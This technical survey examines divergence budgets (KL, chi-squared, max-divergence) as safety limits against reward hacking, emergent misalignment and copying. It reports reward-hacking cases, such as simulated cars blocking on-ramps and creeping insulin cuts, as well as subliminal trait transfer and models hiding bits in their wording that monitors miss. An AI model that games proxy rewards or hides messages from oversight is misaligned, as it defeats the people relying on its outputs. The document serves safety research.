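Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested which divergence better prevents reward hacking. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, earns less true reward than the base policy it started from. Their definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximize it, the cars blocked motorway on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway move faster.

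The experiments used simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdown policy and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, a small grid on which a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF on a language model. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. One policy's action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's because it was only a little more likely to give slightly less insulin. But the small reductions added up, and the patient's typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

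The researchers compared penalizing the KL divergence between action distributions with penalizing the KL divergence between occupancy measures, and also tried both with the chi-squared divergence. They couldn't calculate occupancy measures exactly in large environments, so they trained a second network to tell which policy a state and action came from, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

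| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
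| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

On the glucose task, the penalties on actions prevented the disaster but brought no improvement over the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward on that task, but only 11% on the pandemic task.

The occupancy figures in the table cover pairs of states and actions. A chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18 on traffic, worse than either penalty on actions, so an occupancy penalty isn't always better. The best weights were also chosen using the true reward, which a developer could not do. However, the occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of weights.

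Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on average action divergence can fail no matter how it is scaled. For any f-divergence and any increasing function of the average, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalized score while lowering the true reward. There, the base policy leaves a good state for a permanent bad one with probability 1 − γ per step, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad state. The hacking policy leaves with twice that probability. If γ is 0.99, the probability rises from 1% to 2%, a KL of 0.004 nats per step, and the bad state's share of the time rises from a half to two-thirds. If γ is 0.999, the KL per step is ten times smaller but the shift is about the same.

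For occupancy, they prove a guarantee that uses the chi-squared divergence:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · chi-squared ) ).

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. If r is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy reward rises by 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25. The guarantee holds only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy would never do. Applying it also requires estimating r, which depends on the unknown true reward.

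Chi-squared suits this purpose because it penalizes new behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If an action's probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.006 and the chi-squared divergence is about 1. If the probability rises to one in 100 instead, KL is 14 times larger and chi-squared is 100 times larger. In the RLHF test, chi-squared reached a true reward of 16.94, slightly above KL's 16.81 (the base scored 16.37), and its results varied less between runs.

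The RLHF test had no separate occupancy penalty because one would have been equivalent to the action penalty. Each partial text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the discounted total of the action KLs then equals the KL between occupancy measures. This equivalence no longer holds once an agent uses tools or talks with a user, because different actions can then lead to the same state and the tool's or user's responses are partly random.

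### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty still measures only distance from the base, and a good policy may have to be far from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined this in four small grid environments. In one, an agent earns 1 point per step for each diamond and loses 1 for each rock, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to +10 without changing its true value.

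For each environment, they trained a safe reference policy in a version without the loophole, a hacking policy on the observed reward and an ideal policy on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty weight gave the ideal policy a higher penalized score than the other two. The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which such a weight existed. They turned each trained network into a policy in two ways. The soft policy chose higher-valued actions more often, and the near-greedy policy took the highest-valued action except for a random one 5% of the time.

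| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the reference earns an observed reward of 10, the ideal policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hack earns 30 at a divergence of 4. The ideal policy beats the reference only if the penalty per unit of divergence is below 2, and it beats the hack only if the penalty is above 8, so no penalty works. If the hack's divergence were 20, any penalty between 0.9 and 2 would work. A suitable penalty exists only if the ideal policy gains more observed reward per unit of divergence from the reference than the hack gains per unit of its extra divergence beyond the ideal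 policy.

Replacing the penalty with a hard cap of 2 excludes the hack but doesn't help in this example. An agent could flip a coin at the start of each run to choose between following the reference and the hack. It would earn 20 on average, more than the ideal policy, and its divergence would be at most 2 because KL is convex.

The test by Opryshko and colleagues compares only three fixed policies, but training could find others that have a higher penalized score and are better than the reference. That may partly explain why Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty did so well on their tomato grid, which has the same kind of loophole as Tomato Watering, a spot that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. A large enough weight would always keep the agent close to the reference, but would prevent it from improving. The 2026 results therefore show that in many of these environments, no weight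 gives the ideal policy the highest penalized score of the three, even for a developer who knows the true reward. They don't show that occupancy penalties allow hacking.

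## Which outcomes a safety budget should count

A divergence budget limits only the differences that its outcome space distinguishes. A developer using one as a safety limit therefore has to choose the outcome space before setting the budget's size in nats. The main candidates are whole texts, groups of texts with the same meaning, the states an agent reaches, and a list of named harms with everything else in a single group.

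| Budget over | Harms it limits | Harmless changes that use it up | Measurement | How a model could do harm within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole texts | Any harm that shows in the text | Every change of wording, format or length | Easy with both models' token probabilities | Put the whole budget into one rare, dangerous answer |
| Meaning classes | Harms that fill whole classes | New meanings that do no harm | Needs many samples and a reliable grader | Use a dangerous variant within a permitted class |
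| States reached | Harms that the state description records | New results that do no harm | Needs a simulator or logs of real runs | Cause damage that the description leaves out |
| Named harms | Only those on the list | None | Needs a test for each harm, and many samples if it is rare | Do something that is not on the list |

Counting outcomes by meaning class works best in the medicines example. A cap of 0.1 nats on the KL over meanings accepts the harmless model P and rejects the dangerous model R, which no cap on the string KL can do. However, a budget over texts can be set without knowing in advance what the danger is.

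### Why only a budget over texts covers every event

Let E be any set of texts, such as those that recommend a lethal dose, with probability q(E) under the base model and p(E) under the changed model. If the string KL is at most D nats, the data-processing inequality gives kl(p(E) || q(E)) ≤ D. This holds for every set of texts, including sets of harmful texts that nobody has thought of.

Now suppose that only the meaning-level KL is at most D. If E is a union of classes, an answer's class determines whether it belongs to E, so the same inequality holds. Otherwise, at least one class contains some texts in E and some outside it. A changed model can then express every meaning exactly as often as the base does, but choose a wording from E whenever the class contains one. Its meaning-level KL is zero, which is within even a budget of zero, but p(E) rises to the combined base probability of all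 the classes that E overlaps.

Suppose the base model recommends a painkiller in 60% of its answers to some question and names a lethal dose in one answer in a million. A changed model still recommends the painkiller in 60% of answers, but names a lethal dose every time. If all the recommendations are in one class, its meaning-level KL is zero. Its string KL is about 8 nats, so a cap of 1 nat on string KL would rule out this model and keep lethal doses below 9.5% of answers.

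The proof also applies to the other two choices, since they group texts or runs as well. With a list of named harms, everything off the list forms one class, and the probability of any unlisted harm can rise to that of the whole class.

Choosing the classes therefore requires knowing in advance which differences matter. Someone who gives lethal doses their own class has recognized the danger before measuring anything. A budget over texts covers every harm, but its 9.5% limit is very weak and may not restrict any of them enough.

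### What wording can carry

The gap in a class budget matters partly because differences in wording within a class can do harm by carrying information that readers miss.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that language models can pass traits to one another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same underlying model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on to their students.

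Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens when the meaning of the text is fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. A second judge rejected about 2% of a sample of these. They fine-tuned students on 10,000 paraphrases and compared them with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

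The preference was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. It was two or three points higher for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls was not significant. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

If the paraphrases are as faithful as the judges found, the two teachers' outputs have almost the same distribution over meaning classes, so a budget over classes would miss the difference between them. This matters when somebody trains a model on another model's outputs. A budget over texts would count the difference, but a small cap per answer might not stop a student from learning it, because the student trains on many answers. A cap of 0.01 nats per answer allows a total of 100 nats over 10,000 answers.

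The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two open-weight models trained on number sequences. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

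The transfer of preferences also depended on the system prompt. After a Qwen model was trained with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, its answers mentioned wolves up to 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. When tested without a system prompt, it mentioned wolves at most about 13% of the time. With a prompt naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so it is unclear whether their results depend on LoRA. They also tested only animal preferences, and whether paraphrases can carry dangerous traits remains open.

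A model could also deliberately hide information in its wording. If it has 1,000 equally natural ways to phrase an answer, its choice among them can carry about 10 bits. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that some hidden messages are provably undetectable from the output alone. Comparing models' output probabilities can reveal them, because the model that hides the message gives that exact output a much higher probability than an ordinary model does. A budget over meaning classes would miss such a message.

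### Capping the largest ratio

Max-divergence gives a much tighter limit on rare events than KL does. If it is at most k nats, then changed(x) ≤ e^k · base(x) for every text x. Adding this up over the texts in E gives

p(E) ≤ e^k · q(E).

This bound also covers every event, and a safer base model lowers it proportionally. If the base model produces an event a thousand times less often, the bound on that event is a thousand times lower, whereas the bound under a KL cap hardly falls.

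Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule with this property, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected usefulness, then picks at random from the top few per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction f of the distribution takes any action at most 1/f times as often as the base does (Carey, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, 2019).

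A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of the base model's actions makes no outcome more than ten times as likely, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most one in 100,000. Its max-divergence and KL from the base model are both ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, because the probability ratio is the same for every action it can take. Another policy with the same KL could raise the event's probability to about 20%.

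The bound also limits harms that nobody has specified. If the base distribution causes an average of $1 of unforeseen damage per action, the quantilizer causes an average of at most $10, whatever the damage is. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this guarantee.

Carey shows that the guarantee fails if the part of the goal the designers left out can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. The base distribution's average could then look acceptable because some very good actions make up for terrible ones, and the quantilizer might keep only the terrible ones. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize a flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in one task and did somewhat worse in the other two.

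The factors also multiply over repeated choices. An agent that quantilizes 100 decisions separately, using the top 10% each time, could make a particular sequence of actions 10^100 times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects on practical grounds that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, and that using a smaller top fraction will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

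### A guarantee that allowed verbatim copying

Researchers have applied a max-divergence limit to copyright infringement. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a given work. They call the model k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its max-divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits. This means that p(E) ≤ 2^k · q(E) for any set of outputs E, where p and q are the probabilities under the model and the safe model. If E is the set of texts substantially similar to a novel, the safe model will almost never produce one, and neither will a near access-free model with a small k. Because the bound covers every set of outputs, it holds however a court defines "substantially similar".

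They also show how to build such a model. A developer splits the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one, and trains a model on each half. For each text, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities and divides it by Z, the sum of these smaller values over all texts. Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models. The combined model is then at most 1/Z times as likely to produce any text as the model that never saw the protected work. If the distance is 0.75, the limit is four times as likely.

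Aloni Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying. In one of the paper's two constructions, the training procedure adds a lookup table from the ideas of each work, which copyright does not protect, to its full text. When a user describes the plot of a novel, the model trained on that novel recites it with probability 1, while the other model gives the same text a tiny probability. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, then divides by Z, the sum of these smaller probabilities over all texts. The smaller probability is above zero only for the novel, so the combined model also recites it with probability 1.

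In the other construction, k is fixed and can be arbitrarily small, and the safe model outputs random bits. Each answer may still reveal up to k bits of the training data, so a user who asks often enough can reconstruct all of it. For example, with k at 0.1 bits, a model can answer a question about one bit of the data correctly 53.6% of the time, while the safe model would be right half the time. A user who asks 10,000 times and takes the majority answer has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting that bit wrong.

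The inequality p(E) ≤ 2^k · q(E) is true in both cases. With the lookup table, k depends on the prompt and is enormous for exactly the prompts that lead to copying. With the random bits, the inequality limits each answer separately, but the copying happens across many answers. Cohen designed these as worst cases and notes that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

Cohen's alternative treats the work the user ends up with as the outcome, instead of a single answer, and compares it with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the protected original. He proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any one training item can affect the model, provides such a guarantee. The guarantee requires that no protected expression appears in more than one training item. He considers this feasible for tens of thousands of items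 but hopeless for the data behind a large model.

A safety budget has the same weakness if it applies to each answer separately and the harm builds up over a conversation, or over many users' conversations. The budget then has to treat the whole interaction as the outcome.

### What a budget over texts costs

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) shows that a KL budget over whole texts can work in practice. The method pairs a capable model, which may have memorized protected books, with a small model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it blends the two distributions, staying as close to the capable model as it can without exceeding an allowance of KL from the small one. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens, and some is deducted at the start if the capable model seems to have memorized the prompt. By the chain rule, the KL from the small model over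 the whole text never exceeds the total budget.

Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the capable model and the small one, while keeping fluency and factual accuracy near the capable model's level. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, generation took only about 1.1 times as long. He et al. found that the KL between the two models is a useful sign that the model is starting to reproduce copyrighted text.

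A budget over texts suits copyright because the harm lies in the exact wording. Grouping texts by meaning would put a passage and a paraphrase of it in the same class, although only the passage is a copy.

For most other harms, a budget over texts also restricts harmless rephrasing. The consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues illustrates this restriction. With two models, it picks one at random, draws a text from it, and accepts the text with a probability equal to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for that text, divided by their average. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer. For every possible set of unsafe texts, the output is at most R times as likely to be unsafe as the safer model's output, so nobody has to define "unsafe" or know which model is safer.

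Suppose two harmless models give the same advice in 20 sentences. For each sentence, each model uses a shared phrasing half the time and its own favourite phrasing otherwise. The only text both could write uses the shared phrasing in every sentence, and each model writes it about one time in a million. Even with a million rounds, the method would decline to answer 39% of the time, and its output could be up to a million times as likely to be unsafe as the safer model's. Kalai and colleagues call the small overlap between harmless models a crucial limitation and warn that repeated calls can leak information.

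### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly wrong medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this, and whether a model trained with the penalty could still learn harmless new tasks. The maths figures in the table come from reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the others from ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter one.

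| Test | Fine-tuning without a penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to general questions, after bad medical advice | 19.75% | 1.58% |
| The same, after bad legal advice | 25.29% | 2.21% |
| Correct answers in algebra with swapped operators | 30% to 38% | 0% to 1% |
| Correct answers to questions in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| Correct answers to school maths problems | 90.7% | 87.7% |

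The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the emergent misalignment, but the model could not learn the swapped-operator task at all, in which "+" might mean multiplication. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, which it could not do before, so a KL penalty does not always block new skills. Most of the figures come from single runs.

The penalty compared next-token distributions along training examples written by other models, so it did not measure the string KL that a safety budget needs. But a budget over meanings would also penalize the swapped operators, because "3 + 4 = 12" means something different from "3 + 4 = 7". A budget over named harms would have allowed the new algebra.

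Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix in a small share of ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them low probability. Adding 5% extra data cut misaligned answers after the medical training to 1.48%, and the model could still learn the swapped operators. However, 10.6% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 0.5% under the KL penalty.

### Budgets over states and named harms

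If an agent's safety budget counts the states it reaches, differences in action that lead to the same result don't use up the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalties usually did better than penalties on actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilizing to states. In some states, which the paper calls corrupt, the agent observes a high reward although the true reward may be zero. An agent that maximizes the observed reward may go straight to a corrupt state and stay there. The quantilizing agent instead picks at random among ways of acting, in proportion to how many high-reward states each one keeps visiting.

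If 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and 20 of them are corrupt, this agent's long-run true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. The bound holds wherever the corrupt states are, so nobody has to identify them, but it requires that they are a small share of the states with high observed reward. It also covers only outcomes included in the state description, and a description of an office server would probably leave out whether a user had followed dangerous advice.

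Named harms are the easiest outcomes to define and test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, dangerous content and help with mass-casualty weapons. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers often had very different mixtures of the eight behaviours. A budget with a single "misaligned" class would therefore treat a model that had become sycophantic the same as one that had started helping with weapons.

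Separate classes fix this, and a judge can apply a specific definition more reliably than a vague one. But Domingues and colleagues do not intend their eight behaviours to cover every form of misalignment, so a budget that counts only those eight would not limit other forms.

Once someone has named a harm, they can limit its probability directly, without measuring divergence from a base model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) does this with competing theories about how the world works, whose weights change as evidence comes in. The method multiplies each theory's current weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts for an action, and takes the largest result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds that result divided by the product of δ and the true theory's starting weight.

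This bound is very cautious. If the true theory started with a weight of 1% and δ is 5%, the divisor is 0.0005. A theory with a current weight of 0.1% that predicts harm half the time would raise the bound to 100%, so a system that relied on it would have to refuse the action.

### A split budget

Developers can budget for both texts and meanings, because the string KL is exactly the sum of the meaning-level KL and the wording term. The split budget below is derived from that identity and has not been tested experimentally.

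If the meaning-level KL is at most a nats and the wording term is at most b nats, the string KL is at most a + b, so every set of texts E satisfies kl(p(E) || q(E)) ≤ a + b. If E is a union of meaning classes, it also satisfies the tighter limit kl(p(E) || q(E)) ≤ a.

In the medicines example, the base model gives unsafe advice 2% of the time. Under a cap of 1 nat over texts, the changed model can raise this to p, where

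p · ln(p/0.02) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.98) = 1.

The solution is about 43%. If the 1-nat total is split into 0.05 nats for meaning and 0.95 for wording, the right-hand side becomes 0.05 and the solution falls to about 8%. Model P passes under this split because its 0.62 nats of divergence are all in wording, while model R fails because its 0.35 nats are all in meaning, which exceeds the 0.05 limit.

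Nearly the whole wording allowance could go to a dangerous variant within a permitted class, raising its probability from one in a million to about 9%, almost as high as under the undivided budget. A split budget therefore tightly limits only the dangers that the classes distinguish.

The tight limit also restricts useful changes. If quality depends only on meaning, a limit of 0.05 nats allows an improvement of at most 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 1.41 for 1 nat, according to Aouad and colleagues' formula.

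A developer can set the allowance for semantic divergence by working backwards from the highest acceptable rate of harm. Keeping unsafe advice below 3% requires an allowance of only 0.0022 nats. This is hard to check because sampling error alone adds about 0.05 nats to the estimate with 20 answers from each model, and still adds 0.001 nats with 1,000.

Grading errors also weaken the limit. If the grader mislabels one answer in ten, a model whose labels are within 0.05 nats of the base's could give unsafe advice up to 16% of the time, compared with 8% if the grader made no errors. The change in meaning that the grader misses would count as a change in wording, which has plenty of allowance left.

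### Whether the base model matters more

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the model acting as a teacher learned to say nothing. They attribute the problem to the base model rather than the choice of outcomes, and propose a pessimistic imitator meant to exclude anything the trusted people would never do.

The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people behave and drops any whose weight is too small compared with the better ones. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. Suppose three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, and give an alternative 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. The imitator takes the action with probability 0.85 and the alternative with probability 0.05. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.10.

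If the set contains the hypothesis that correctly describes the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the trusted people, because the log ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is at least as large as its log ratio to theirs. A policy with finite KL from the imitator therefore never does anything the trusted people would never do. This rules out every harm they always avoid, without anyone having to list those harms.

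Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model. A group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might share a blind spot. The imitator also needs people available to help it, although the chance that it asks them falls towards zero over time. Staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

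A better base model would make every kind of budget safer, but it would not make KL a tighter limit on harms that the trusted people occasionally cause.

The outcome space also affects how useful the pessimistic imitator would be. Suppose two hypotheses remain about how doctors answer the question about the two medicines. Under the first, they say "No, don't take them together" 97% of the time and "You shouldn't combine them" 1% of the time. The second reverses these figures. Both give each of the two "yes" answers a probability of 1%. The imitator gives each text the lower of its two probabilities, which is 1% for all four texts, so it answers 4% of the time and asks for help the other 96%, although both hypotheses agree on the advice.

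If the imitator instead takes the lowest probability of each meaning, it assigns 98% to "no" and 2% to "yes", and it never needs to ask. The same proof works for meanings, but it then covers only harms made up of whole classes of meaning.
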